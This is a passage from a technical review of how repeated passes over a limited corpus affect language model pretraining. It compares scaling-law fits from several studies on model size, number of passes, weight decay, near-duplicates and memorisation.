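Chai and Xiong also trained five sizes of model, from 23 million to 361 million parameters, for 1 to 16 passes. Their training budgets ranged from 5 to 300 tokens per parameter, repeats included. Across these runs, the cost compared with fresh text followed a single quantity:

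$$z = (R-1)\,\frac{N}{U} \qquad \text{cost} \approx 0.020\,z^{1.07}\ \text{bits per byte}$$

This z is the same combination of passes, parameters and unique tokens as in the simplest overfitting penalty, and the penalty is again almost proportional to it. N must include the embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary and make up a large part of a small model. Measured per token, the penalty is very roughly two to three times what Lovelace and colleagues found. Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay, which probably explains part of the difference.

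In these runs, a token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh token at every budget. (Values above 1 are probably measurement noise.) The average value then fell with further passes, and reached one half after approximately

$$R_c \approx 2.7\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{0.24}$$

passes, where D/N is training tokens per parameter. The measured figure was four to five passes for budgets of up to 20 tokens per parameter and about ten for budgets of 300. The size of the model hardly mattered. Since this is an average over all repeated tokens, those in the last pass are worth less than half.

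The effective-data formula gives much higher values for repeated tokens. With R* = 15, a repeated token's average value falls to half that of a fresh one at about 25 passes. Even with the lowest refitted R*, this happens at about 13. Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay, which probably lowered their figures, so a well-regularised model may tolerate more passes than they found. The studies agree that a second pass is nearly as good as new text. They agree less about the fourth, since Chai and Xiong found that repeated tokens in a four-pass run were worth only about 0.6 times as much as fresh ones at 5 to 10 training tokens per parameter.

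These formulas can be applied to the specialist models of the previous section:

| Model | Passes | z | Estimated cost against fresh text (bits per byte) | Passes to half value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wieszcz-XIX | 2.00 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 6.5 |
| TypewriterLM | 2.59 | 0.21 | 0.004 | 5.5 |
| BioMedLM | 8.67 | 0.60 | 0.012 | 8.4 |
| Galactica | 4.25 | 3.7 | 0.08 | 3.7 |

Three of these models are far larger than any that Chai and Xiong used to fit the formulas, and Galactica is also outside the tested range of tokens per parameter, so the figures are only rough guides. Still, they match what the developers saw. Galactica has by far the highest z, and its loss rose at the start of the fifth pass. BioMedLM made twice as many passes as Galactica, but it had more than ten times as much unique text per parameter, and its loss was still falling at the end of training.

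### A disagreement about tokens per parameter

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, reach the opposite conclusion about how the value of repetition changes with tokens per parameter. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters and kept the effective-data formula, but let R* depend on the model and the corpus:

$$R^{*} = K\left(\frac{U}{N}\right)^{-0.42} N^{-0.41}$$

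K is a fitted constant. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, the formula gives an R* of about 19 for the smallest model and about 4 for the largest. For the largest model, R* falls from about 7 to about 2 as unique tokens per parameter rise from 5 to 80. Repetition would then be worth least for models that already have plenty of unique text for their size, whereas Chai and Xiong found that repeated tokens keep more of their value as tokens per parameter rise.

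The difference may come from the method. Qin and colleagues infer the value of repeated tokens from a scaling law fitted to all their runs. Once a model has trained on a lot of text, more text barely changes its loss, so a tiny error in the fitted loss becomes a large error in the equivalent number of tokens. Chai and Xiong tried this method on their own runs and found no consistent trend in how the value varied with tokens per parameter. The trend appeared when they instead read the values directly off measured single-pass losses.

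Direct measurement is also imprecise when the loss is nearly flat. In one run, Chai and Xiong trained a 59-million-parameter model for two passes over 25 billion tokens and estimated that a repeated token was worth 0.85 of a fresh one. A change of 0.002 bits per byte in the final loss, about the size of the noise between runs, could lower that estimate to 0.63 or raise it to 1.12. The two teams also used different amounts of weight decay, so it is not yet clear which trend applies to a well-tuned model.

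The formula from Qin and colleagues seems to overestimate how much repeated text raises the loss of large models. For the 8.7-billion-parameter model trained on four passes through its text, the formula gives a loss about 2% higher than with fresh text, but Muennighoff and colleagues measured a difference of 0.5%. Some of this gap could come from differences in the text and training settings, but the model is also more than ten times larger than any used to fit the formula.

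### Spacing, type of text and tokenisation

Two runs with the same model size, corpus size and number of passes can still end with different losses. The largest difference Chai and Xiong found came from the spacing of repeats. They divided a corpus of 1 billion tokens into pieces and trained models on them in different orders. In the usual order, the model trains on the whole corpus before repeating any of it. When they instead repeated each piece several times in a row, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte, far more than repetition itself raised it in most of their runs. Shuffling the order of the pieces within each pass changed the loss by less than 0.01.

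Developers often check for overfitting by comparing the loss on training text with the loss on unseen text, and treat a growing gap as a warning. That check would not have revealed this damage. For a 511-million-parameter model trained for eight passes, repeating pieces in a row shrank the gap from 0.10 to 0.005 bits per byte while the loss on unseen text rose. Developers therefore need to watch the loss on unseen text as well as the gap.

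The value of a repeated token also depends on the type of text. Chai and Xiong trained a 59-million-parameter model separately on seven kinds of text, with 200 million unique tokens of each. All seven runs improved for the first four or eight passes. By 16 passes, the loss on computer code had risen 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss on books had not risen at all. In general, the loss rose more on text with lower entropy, meaning that a small set of common tokens makes up more of the text. The correlation was strong (−0.89), but it is based on only seven sources and one model size.

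This could matter for specialist corpora such as contracts, company filings and clinical notes, which often contain a lot of standard wording. They may tolerate fewer passes than novels or newspapers, though none of the seven sources tested this directly. Smaller differences between texts seem to matter much less. When Lovelace and colleagues repeated their experiments on a subset of their web text filtered for educational content, the overfitting coefficient P changed by only 5%.

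A developer can also vary how the tokeniser splits the text on each pass. A word that the model first reads as one token might appear as two or three shorter tokens the next time, so the model sees the same text in a slightly different form. Chai and Xiong tested this on models with 45 million parameters:

| Passes | Change in loss from varying the tokens (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.021 |
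| 4 | +0.010 |
| 8 | −0.022 |
| 16 | −0.154 |

Varying how the text is split into tokens helps only when the developer repeats the text many times. It removed about three quarters of the rise in loss between 4 and 16 passes. It also takes more compute, because splitting the same text into shorter pieces produces more tokens.

### Documents that mean the same thing

The formulas above count a token as repeated only if the model has already read that exact passage. But a news agency's report may appear in dozens of newspapers with small changes, and many court judgments restate the same rule. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) studies whether such near-duplicates act like repeats during training.

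A document's gradient is the direction in which it would push the model's parameters during training. If two documents have similar gradients, the model learns much the same thing from both. Kazdan and colleagues compared the gradient of each of 1,000 web documents with those of altered versions, including translations into Chinese, French and German. In weaker models, the gradients mostly reflected surface features such as the language, and several kinds of altered version were no closer to the original than an unrelated document was. In more capable models, a document and its translation had clearly more similar gradients. The same corpus may therefore contain less distinct text for a capable model than for a weak one.

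Near-duplicates also become more common as a corpus grows. Kazdan and colleagues compared 192 million educational web pages by meaning, and found that the similarity between a page and its closest match rose slowly up to about 10 million documents, then much faster than the earlier trend predicted. A specialist corpus may reach this point sooner because it covers fewer topics, but the team did not test one.

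Kazdan and colleagues then trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on limited pools of documents. The smallest models did about as well as with unlimited text, while the larger ones fell increasingly far behind. However, the pools contained exact repeats, which the team used as a worst-case substitute for duplicates in meaning because their models were too small to recognise those. The larger models also trained on more tokens from the same pool, so they saw each document more often. The experiment shows that a limited corpus can make larger models worse even when small trial runs show little effect, but it does not measure how much harm near-duplicates do.

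### Why a larger corpus can stand more passes

In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) argue that the value of a pass should depend on the size of the corpus, which it does not in the effective-data formula with a constant R*. They study linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. Because this model is much simpler than a language model, they can prove how repetition affects the error.

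They ask how many times larger a corpus would have to be for one pass over it to match R passes over the original. They call this ratio the effective reuse rate. In their basic case, the error above the unavoidable minimum is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)}{8\lambda_{\min}}\cdot\frac{\log(RU)}{RU}\ \ \text{if } R \ll \log U, \qquad \frac{\sigma^2 d}{2U}\ \ \text{if } R \gg \log U$$

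Here U is the number of training examples, d is the number of inputs and σ² is the amount of noise in the examples. H describes how the inputs vary together, and its smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, is the variation in the direction where the inputs vary least.

The first expression depends only on R × U, the total number of training steps. Most of the error at this stage comes from incomplete training, and an extra pass over old examples reduces it almost as much as new data would. The second expression does not contain R, because the remaining error comes from noise in the examples, which rereading them cannot remove. The change from the first expression to the second happens when the number of passes is comparable to log U, so a larger corpus allows more useful passes.

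However, log U grows slowly, increasing by only 11% when the corpus goes from 1 billion to 10 billion examples. Yan and colleagues also analyse a case closer to natural language, with a few common features and many rare ones. In that case, the limit on useful repetition grows as a power of the corpus size, which can be much faster.

They tested the idea on a language model with 300 million parameters, using corpora of 200 million to 2 billion tokens and 100 passes. They recorded the number of passes at which the effective reuse rate fell to 75% of the number of passes made. This was just over five passes for a corpus of 1 billion tokens. It was higher for larger corpora, but a tenfold increase in corpus size added fewer than two passes. The trend agrees with the formula for z, in which each extra pass loses less value when the corpus is larger, for a model of a given size.

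The logarithmic result applies to training with a constant learning rate, but developers usually lower the rate towards the end of a run. Yan and colleagues show that with a falling rate, a single pass in the basic case comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible error, so the benefit of repetition has a fixed upper limit, however large the corpus is. The theory explains why corpus size can matter, but developers cannot use it to calculate how many passes to make.

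### Memorisation

A model trained many times on the same passage may also learn to reproduce it word for word, a problem that validation loss does not measure. Kazdan and colleagues name this memorisation as one of the known harms of duplicated text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that removing duplicates did not improve their benchmark scores, but noted that it might still reduce memorisation, which those benchmarks do not test.

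Validation loss can keep falling while the model memorises parts of its training text, so the number of passes that gives the lowest loss may not be safe for private or copyrighted material. A hospital that trains on patient records, or a publisher that trains on licensed articles, could have reason to stop earlier. Developers need to test separately whether the model reproduces passages from its corpus.

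## Choosing model size and passes for a fixed corpus

A developer who has collected all the available domain text, and does not want to add any other kind, mainly has to decide whether to use the training compute on a larger model or on more passes. Training compute in FLOPs is roughly 6 × N × U × R, where N is the number of parameters, U is the fixed number of tokens in the corpus, and R is the number of passes. For a corpus of 500 million tokens, 2×10^19 FLOPs is enough for ten passes with a 700-million-parameter model or three passes with a 2.2-billion-parameter one.

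*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this problem. In the first, the compute budget is fixed and the developer wants the best way to split it between model size and passes. In the second, compute is effectively unlimited and the developer wants the lowest loss the corpus can give. Owners of small corpora often face the second version. Three research groups have published conflicting rules for splitting the compute.

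### Smaller models with more passes

Muennighoff and colleagues trained 93 models on the same 100 million tokens, varying the model size and number of passes, and smaller sets of models on 400 million and 1.5 billion tokens. For one pass over 100 million tokens, the Chinchilla law gives a model of about 7 million parameters. The best models had roughly 20 to 60 times as many parameters, with the number of passes increased by a similar factor, and their loss was less than half that of the one-pass model. A small corpus can support a much larger model than the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter suggests if the developer repeats the text, though there is disagreement about how to balance model size and passes.

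The effective-data formula discounts repeated tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues discount extra parameters in the same way:

$$N' = N_1 + N_1 R_N^{*}\left(1 - e^{-(N/N_1-1)/R_N^{*}}\right)$$

Here N₁ is the best model size for a single pass, about one parameter for every 20 unique tokens. N′ replaces N in the Chinchilla formula. The fitted value of R_N* was 5.3, compared with 15.4 for passes, so extra parameters lose their value about three times as fast as extra passes. For 10 billion unique tokens, N₁ is about 510 million, and a model with 5 billion parameters has an N′ of only 2.7 billion.

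For a fixed corpus, model size and the number of passes should both increase as compute grows, but passes should increase faster. The resulting model is smaller than the one the Chinchilla law would give for the same compute if repeated tokens were as good as new ones.

Muennighoff and colleagues tested the rule with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3×10^21 FLOPs. The Chinchilla split for that budget is 8.7 billion parameters and about seven passes. Their own split used 27% fewer parameters, about 6.4 billion, which left enough compute for nearly ten passes. The smaller model reached a lower loss. Among the studies discussed here, this is still the largest comparison of allocation rules that used trained models.

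"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" applies its formula to Meta's Galactica, which has 120 billion parameters and was trained for 4.25 passes. The formula predicts that the same compute would have produced a better model with 40 billion parameters and 12.75 passes. Nobody has trained that alternative, and the formula came from models with at most 9 billion parameters.

### Larger models with fewer passes

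Lovelace and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with their overfitting penalty, which grows faster than linearly with the number of extra passes. At low compute, extra passes add little penalty, so the best split includes more of them. Past a certain budget, the best number of passes falls, and all additional compute goes into model size.

To test this, they trained models using the split between model size and passes that each of three formulas gave for the same corpus and compute budget. The formulas were their own, the Chinchilla law with repeated tokens counted as new, and the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues with constants fitted to the new runs. They report the results as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

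The table gives the results for 500 million unique tokens and 2×10^19 FLOPs, and breaks down the loss that the overfitting formula predicts for each model. Each predicted loss includes 1.84 that is unavoidable.

| Source of the split | Parameters | Passes | Size penalty | Text penalty | Overfitting penalty | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla law | 700 million | 10 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 3.05 | 3.02 | 20.4 |
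| Effective-data formula | 950 million | 7 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 2.98 | 2.96 | 19.3 |
| Overfitting formula | 2.2 billion | 3 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 2.91 | 2.88 | 17.7 |

The large model has a higher penalty for having processed fewer tokens, but its lower combined penalty for size and overfitting more than makes up for this. The repeated runs used to fit the formula stopped at 500 million parameters, yet the prediction for the large model, which is more than four times that size, was off by only 0.04.

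The split between model size and passes mattered less at lower compute budgets. With 10^19 FLOPs and the same corpus, the three splits ranged from 390 million parameters and eight passes, with a perplexity of 19.0, to 700 million parameters and five passes, with a perplexity of 18.5. The larger model was still better, and the difference was larger than the noise between runs. When Lovelace and colleagues repeated two of their runs, the perplexities changed by 0.04 or less.

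Some features of the test may have favoured large models. The team used the same learning rate for every size, although small models usually train best at a higher rate than large ones. They also measured loss only at the end of training, which ignores any lower loss the ten-pass model reached earlier. On their 19 language tasks, the 2.2-billion-parameter model also did better than the two models it was compared with, scoring 1.34 bits per byte against 1.38 and 1.40. The 700-million-parameter model trained with half the compute did better still, at 1.30, but a repeat of that run scored 1.36, so differences of this size may be noise.

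### The borrowed baseline

Lovelace and colleagues traced the conflicting advice to an early choice in the 2023 analysis. The effective-data formula has one set of constants for training on fresh text and another for how repeated tokens and extra parameters lose value. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted the fresh-text constants to 54 results that Hoffmann and colleagues had published for C4, rather than to their own runs. Both teams used C4, a public collection of web text.

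Differences in tokenisers, cleaning and training code can change the constants even when the text is the same. The borrowed constants explained only 71% of the variation in loss among the 29 runs in which Muennighoff and colleagues made a single pass, while constants fitted directly to those runs explained 99%. Repetition could not have caused this error, because these runs had none. But the discount on extra parameters partly compensated for the error, so it looked more important than it was. After refitting, R_N* rose from 5.3 to 3,294, which means that extra parameters keep practically all their value. This reverses the advice, so the best model for repeated text is larger than the Chinchilla split would give.

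Lovelace and colleagues show this reversal for a corpus of 25 billion tokens, but only by calculation. The only comparison of trained models at that corpus size is the 2023 test, in which the smaller model performed better.

The refit can also explain that result. The losing model's size, 8.7 billion parameters, was calculated from the borrowed constants. With the constants that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to the published single-pass runs, the best size for 9.3×10^21 FLOPs of new text is about 5.5 billion parameters, and even without repetition a 6.4-billion-parameter model should beat an 8.7-billion-parameter one by about 0.005. Discounting the repeated tokens then raises the best size to about 6.7 billion. The 2023 test is good evidence that 8.7 billion parameters was too many for that budget, but it does not show that repetition was the reason.

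### Growing size and passes together

Chai and Xiong give a third answer. They fitted a loss formula to single-pass runs of models with 23 million to 361 million parameters, added their measured cost of repetition, and looked for the best split at each level of compute. The best splits kept the ratio of training tokens to parameters almost constant, at 16 to 24, slightly below the 25 that the same fit gives for fresh text. If τ is that ratio, then

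$$N = \sqrt{\frac{C}{6\tau}} \qquad R = \frac{\tau N}{U}$$

Four times the compute therefore pays for a model twice as large that makes twice as many passes.

This continues only up to a point. For 500 million unique tokens, the lowest predicted loss is at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, and for 1 billion tokens it is at 297 million parameters and 5.6 passes. The compute for the larger corpus is

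$$6 \times (2.97\times10^{8}) \times 10^{9} \times 5.6 \approx 10^{19}\ \text{FLOPs}$$

which a single GPU at the pace assumed in the first section would finish in about eight hours. With a quarter of that compute, the best split is about 140 million parameters and three passes. With more than 10^19 FLOPs, every split that Chai and Xiong considered gave a higher predicted loss, because a larger model and more passes both increase overfitting.

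At these two points the corpus has about three unique tokens per parameter, so the model is roughly six times larger than the 20-to-1 ratio would give for one pass. The same proportion would give a model of about 2 billion parameters for Kocur's 6.69 billion tokens of historical Polish. Training it would take 16 times the compute of the 349-million-parameter model, or roughly $1,100 at the same price. This extrapolates to a model more than five times larger than any in the fit, and to noisier text.

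The exact split between model size and passes matters little before the limit. A developer who ignores the loss penalty from repeating data would choose a model up to a fifth smaller and train it for more passes, but the loss would be at most 0.002 bits per byte higher.

### Where extra compute stops helping

The limit of 10^19 FLOPs for 1 billion tokens applies to the range Chai and Xiong examined, which excluded models above 361 million parameters and runs with fewer than five training tokens per parameter. The best model may lie outside this range. The lowest loss they measured at 500 million tokens, after small adjustments for corpus size, came from their largest model, trained for four passes.

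Their other experiments include larger models. In one set of runs, they trained eight sizes of model, up to 2 billion parameters, on the same 1 billion tokens. Here are the losses in bits per byte for the four largest, arranged so that each row has about the same compute, with the number of passes in brackets:

| Compute (FLOPs) | 252 million parameters | 511 million | 1 billion | 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
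| 6×10^18 | 1.007 (4) | 1.028 (2) | 1.070 (1) | |
| 1.2×10^19 | 0.999 (8) | 0.994 (4) | 1.006 (2) | 1.054 (1) |
| 2.4×10^19 | 1.008 (16) | 0.993 (8) | 0.979 (4) | 0.989 (2) |
| 4.9×10^19 | 1.028 (32) | 1.025 (16) | 1.001 (8) | 0.964 (4) |

In every row, the model trained for four passes did best. Above 10^19 FLOPs, more compute still lowered the loss, as long as all of the increase went into making the model larger. Each result comes from a single run, but most of the differences are well above the noise of about 0.002. The results support Lovelace and colleagues' advice to stop adding passes and enlarge the model, at least up to 2 billion parameters.

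Lovelace and colleagues also found a limit. For 500 million tokens, their fitted surface has its lowest loss at roughly 900 million parameters and a little over four passes, which takes about 1.2×10^19 FLOPs. In practice, going beyond this to 2×10^19 FLOPs with a 2.2-billion-parameter model lowered perplexity from 18.5 to 17.7. Perplexity rose to 18.2 when they used 3×10^19 FLOPs to train a 5-billion-parameter model for two passes. With 250 million tokens, perplexity also rose slightly, from 22.9 to 23.1, when they increased compute from 5×10^18 to 10^19 FLOPs and model size from 700 million to 3 billion parameters. These results are for ordinary weight decay, and stronger weight decay moved the limit considerably further.

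For the same 500 million tokens, then, the two fitted surfaces put the best number of passes at between four and six, but the best model size at 164 million parameters in one case and about 900 million in the other. Several differences between the studies could contribute to this gap:

| | Chai and Xiong | Lovelace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Muon | AdamW |
| Weight decay | None | 0.1 |
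| Largest model in the repeated runs behind the allocation rule | 361 million parameters | 500 million parameters |
| Largest model trained on repeated text | 2 billion parameters | 5 billion parameters |
| Best training tokens per parameter if all text were new | About 25 | About 7 to 11 at the budgets tested |

The optimiser is the procedure that turns each batch of prediction errors into changes to the parameters. AdamW is the usual choice and Muon is a newer one. Chai and Xiong compared the two on a 59-million-parameter model with a fixed number of training tokens. Replacing fresh text with four passes over a smaller corpus raised the loss by 0.011 bits per byte with Muon and by 0.005 with AdamW. Eight passes raised it by 0.048 with Muon and by 0.036 with AdamW. The increase in loss from repetition therefore depends on the optimiser, and weight decay reduces it.

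The last row of the table may matter most. Even before any allowance for repetition, the runs by Lovelace and colleagues imply models two to three times larger for the same number of tokens. This may be partly because they used a single learning rate, which could have been too low for the small models. A developer who copies another team's allocation rule also copies that team's baseline, the same mistake that distorted the 2023 advice. A few low-compute, single-pass runs on the developer's own corpus would show which baseline is closer.

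*Practical Scaling Laws* deals with the case of unlimited compute directly. Its loss formula depends on the sum

$$\frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{(UR)^{\beta}} + \frac{c\,N^{\gamma}}{U^{\delta}}$$

The terms stand for too small a model, too little training and overfitting. With unlimited passes, the middle term vanishes. The other two pull in opposite directions as N grows, and their sum is lowest at

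$$N_{\text{best}} = \left(\frac{\alpha\,a}{\gamma\,c}\,U^{\delta}\right)^{1/(\alpha+\gamma)}$$

Any finite corpus therefore has a best model size, and a larger model does worse however long it trains. The formula's loss is the lowest reached at any time during training, so stopping at the best moment does not remove this limit on model size. The formula predicted held-out runs from the 2023 dataset more accurately than the effective-data formula did.

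Muennighoff and colleagues had seen the same effect when they trained very large models on 100 million tokens for a single pass. Models with more than 2 billion parameters had clearly higher loss than those with 200 million to 1 billion. As with extra passes, they expected better regularisation to remove the difference. If they are right, the best model size depends on the training method as much as on the corpus.

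### Why larger models sometimes need fewer passes

Developers usually test their settings on a small model before training the large one. Whether the best number of passes for the small model also suits the large one depends on how much text the small model gets.

Chai and Xiong measured this in the runs on 1 billion tokens. The number of passes that gave the lowest loss fell steadily with size:

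| Parameters | Passes at the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| 127 million | 15.3 |
| 252 million | 7.9 |
| 511 million | 5.8 |
| 1 billion | 4.1 |
| 2 billion | 3.6 |

Models with 59 million parameters or fewer showed no clear rise in loss even after 64 passes. The 2-billion-parameter model, by contrast, ended 32 passes with a loss 0.5 bits per byte higher than after one. For the five models in the table, the best number of passes was approximately

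$$R_{\text{best}} \approx 4.5\left(\frac{U}{N}\right)^{0.51}$$

A given model stops improving after some number of passes over the corpus, even with unlimited compute. When the compute budget is fixed, the best number of passes may be lower, because the compute could go into a larger model.

In a separate experiment, the corpus grew with the model, at 2.5 unique tokens per parameter. The best number of passes over web text stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 for models from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For computer code, it fell slightly as the models grew, from 3.1 to 2.5.

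The simplest overfitting formula explains most of the contrast. An extra pass lowers the text penalty, B/(UR)^β, and raises the overfitting penalty, P(R − 1)N/U. The loss is lowest where the two effects are equal:

$$R_{\text{best}} = \left(\frac{\beta B}{P}\cdot\frac{U^{1-\beta}}{N}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

If the corpus size U is fixed and the model size N grows, each extra pass does more harm without adding more benefit, so the best number of passes falls. If U grows in proportion to N, the harm per pass stays the same and the benefit shrinks only slowly. With β = 0.43, the value from Lovelace and colleagues, the formula predicts that a model 16 times larger needs about one seventh as many passes on a fixed corpus, but nearly half as many if the corpus grows with it. The measured changes were smaller in both cases. The best number of passes fell to about one quarter on the fixed corpus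 and barely changed for web text when the corpus grew. The formula predicts the direction of the change correctly but is too crude to set the number of passes.

A trial run with a smaller model should therefore use a proportionally smaller piece of the corpus. A developer who plans to train a 1-billion-parameter model on 5 billion tokens can learn more about the right number of passes from a 100-million-parameter model trained on 500 million tokens than from the same small model trained on all 5 billion.

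An older study also fits this explanation, though it seemed to contradict the case for repetition. In *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*, Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023) trained T5 models, which learn by filling in missing pieces of text, with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Each model processed about 34 billion tokens, from either all new text, 64 passes over 537 million tokens or 256 passes over 134 million. Repetition made the models worse, especially the larger ones. The largest model, when trained on 134 million tokens, did worse than the next largest trained on 537 million, despite using more compute.

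The formula for z predicts this result because U was fixed across model sizes, so the result does not mean that large models tolerate repetition badly in general. The repetition was also extreme. For the largest model and the smallest corpus, z is about 5,000, compared with 0.6 for a typical run of four passes at 20 training tokens per parameter. The study indicates the direction of the effect but not how much four or eight passes would harm performance.

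Xue and colleagues also tested the effects of parameters and compute separately, since the two normally rise together. They doubled the parameters without adding much compute by using a mixture of experts, and halved them by using each layer twice. More parameters meant more overfitting. When they kept the parameters fixed and raised the compute per token up to fourfold, overfitting did not clearly increase. A mixture-of-experts model with 701 million total parameters overfitted almost exactly like an ordinary model with 784 million, although it used only 39% of the compute. A developer with a small corpus should therefore count all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model, including those inactive on any one token.

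The T5 results also depended on dropout. Without it, adding parameters could make a model worse, but with a carefully chosen dropout rate, models kept improving as they grew to 2.8 billion parameters on only 134 million tokens. They still performed much worse than models trained on fresh text.

### Whether Galactica was too large

The argument that Galactica should have had 40 billion parameters instead of 120 billion relied on the heavy discount for extra parameters, which disappears in the refit. Without that discount, the best size for Galactica's compute is still well below 120 billion. The refitted constants for fresh text put it at about 37 billion parameters if all the text were new. With the refitted discount on repeated tokens, it rises to about 47 billion, with around 11 passes.

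The overfitting formulas give less consistent results. The table compares Galactica with the proposed alternative, using constants the two teams fitted to the 2023 runs. Every figure is an extrapolation, because the largest of those runs had less than a tenth of Galactica's parameters and used ordinary web text.

| Formula | Predicted loss, 120 billion parameters and 4.25 passes | Predicted loss, 40 billion parameters and 12.75 passes |
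|---|---|---|
| Effective data, original constants | 2.09 | 2.07 |
| Effective data, refitted | 2.15 | 2.14 |
| Simplest overfitting penalty | 2.16 | 2.14 |
| Four-constant overfitting penalty | 2.30 | 2.36 |

Only the four-constant penalty favours the real Galactica, but its predictions at this scale don't match the training results. It predicts that a 120-billion-parameter model's loss would be lowest after about two passes over this corpus, and that by the fourth pass it would be higher than after the first. Taylor and colleagues saw the validation loss fall over four passes. A falling learning rate may account for some of that improvement, but the formula probably overstates the harm from repeating data.

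Xue and colleagues suggest that Galactica could make four passes without overfitting because its developers used dropout, which the formula leaves out. Taylor and colleagues had instead suggested that their careful selection of text might be the reason. Xue and colleagues tested that idea on a small scale by training one model on 134 million tokens of Wikipedia and another on the same amount of C4. After 256 passes, both models did worse than with fresh text by similar amounts, so cleaner text did not seem to help.

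The proposed 12.75 passes look doubtful too. The rule for the best number of passes gives 4.2 for Galactica, close to the 4.25 used in its training, and only about seven for a 40-billion-parameter model on the same text. That rule comes from models with at most 2 billion parameters, trained without weight decay or dropout, so the real limits could be higher. Muennighoff and colleagues also think Galactica's developers stopped too early. In their own 8.7-billion-parameter models, loss rose briefly at the start of a new pass and then kept falling.

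A model of perhaps 40 to 60 billion parameters would probably have matched or beaten Galactica for the same training compute, and would have needed less than half the compute to run. The formulas that favour the smaller model predict that its loss would be only about 0.02 lower, a difference too small to trust when extrapolating this far from the measured runs.

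## Training methods that let a larger model use a small corpus

Muennighoff and colleagues found that loss rose when a model was too large for its corpus or was trained on it too many times, and they expected better regularisation to prevent this. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested this with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, whereas the Chinchilla ratio gives 10 million for a corpus of that size.

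With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a tenfold increase in parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1, even though the team tuned the learning rate and the number of passes for each model. The 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one. When the team tuned the weight decay as well, each larger model beat the smaller ones, so the earlier size limit came from the training settings.

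### Weight decay up to 30 times the usual value

Each training step updates every parameter as follows, with weight decay as the second term in the bracket:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(g + \lambda\theta)$$

Here θ is a parameter, η is the learning rate, g is the change the optimiser calculates from the prediction errors, and λ is the weight decay. Kim and colleagues found these settings best for 200 million tokens:

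| Parameters | Weight decay (λ) | Passes | Peak learning rate (η) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 | 0.003 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 | 0.003 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 | 0.001 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 | 0.001 |

With the largest model's settings, a parameter that the text no longer reinforces loses half its value in about 220 steps at the peak learning rate, or roughly a quarter of a pass. With a weight decay of 0.1, halving would take about 6,900 steps, longer than the whole run. Strong weight decay probably helps because details found in only one document fade before the model sees that document again, while patterns common to many documents keep being reinforced.

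The settings depend on each other, so the team searched for them jointly. They started from a guess, raised and lowered one setting at a time, moved to any better combination, and stopped when no single change helped. When they took the shortcut of reusing the 150-million-parameter model's weight decay for larger models, the loss no longer fell steadily with size. Runs with strong weight decay also start slowly and catch up only near the end, so a developer who compares runs halfway through would pick the wrong one.

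For the tuned models, the loss followed

$$L = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

with N in billions of parameters. Since the loss keeps falling as N grows, Kim and colleagues compare recipes by the limit that the loss approaches, here 3.43, and not by the loss at a fixed compute budget. To reach 3.43 with ordinary weight decay, a developer would need 2.29 times as much text. The 1.4-billion-parameter model they actually trained was already equivalent to 2.09 times as much.

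The formula also implies that going beyond 1.4 billion parameters would lower the loss by less than 0.04, so there was little reason to train very large models on this corpus, even though strong weight decay made it safe to do so.

### When strong weight decay pays

Lovelace and colleagues repeated their grid of runs with a weight decay of 1.0 instead of 0.1, keeping every other setting the same. The coefficient P of their overfitting penalty fell by about 70%, from 0.023 to roughly 0.007. However, the stronger weight decay gave a higher loss at every compute budget when the models trained on their text only once.

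Strong weight decay is therefore worth using only when the developer has enough compute for overfitting to become the larger problem. For 250 million unique tokens, the fitted formulas put the crossover at about 3.2×10^18 FLOPs, and for 500 million at about 10^19. The team then trained the model that the formula recommended for each setting:

| Unique tokens | Compute (FLOPs) | Weight decay 0.1 | Perplexity | Weight decay 1.0 | Perplexity |
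|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3×10^18 | 350 million parameters, 6 passes | 23.4 | 350 million, 6 passes | 22.9 |
| 250 million | 5×10^18 | 700 million, 5 passes | 22.9 | 550 million, 6 passes | 21.7 |
| 250 million | 10^19 | 3 billion, 2 passes | 23.1 | 1 billion, 6 passes | 20.3 |
| 500 million | 10^19 | 700 million, 5 passes | 18.5 | 830 million, 4 passes | 18.8 |
| 500 million | 3×10^19 | 5 billion, 2 passes | 18.2 | 2.5 billion, 4 passes | 16.6 |

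At the largest budget for each corpus, the formula's optimal model is smaller and trains for more passes with strong weight decay than with ordinary weight decay. Teams may therefore disagree over how to split compute partly because they regularised their models to different degrees.

The crossover rises about threefold when the corpus doubles. If that trend held, it would be near 10^21 FLOPs for Kocur's 6.69 billion tokens of Polish, more than 30 times the compute used to train the 349-million-parameter model. Two points are weak evidence for a trend, but a weight decay of 1.0 is probably of little use at ordinary ratios of text to model size. These runs also used only web text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* reports that general text mixed with a scarce corpus also has a regularising effect, so the best weight decay for a mixture may differ.

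### Several models instead of one larger model

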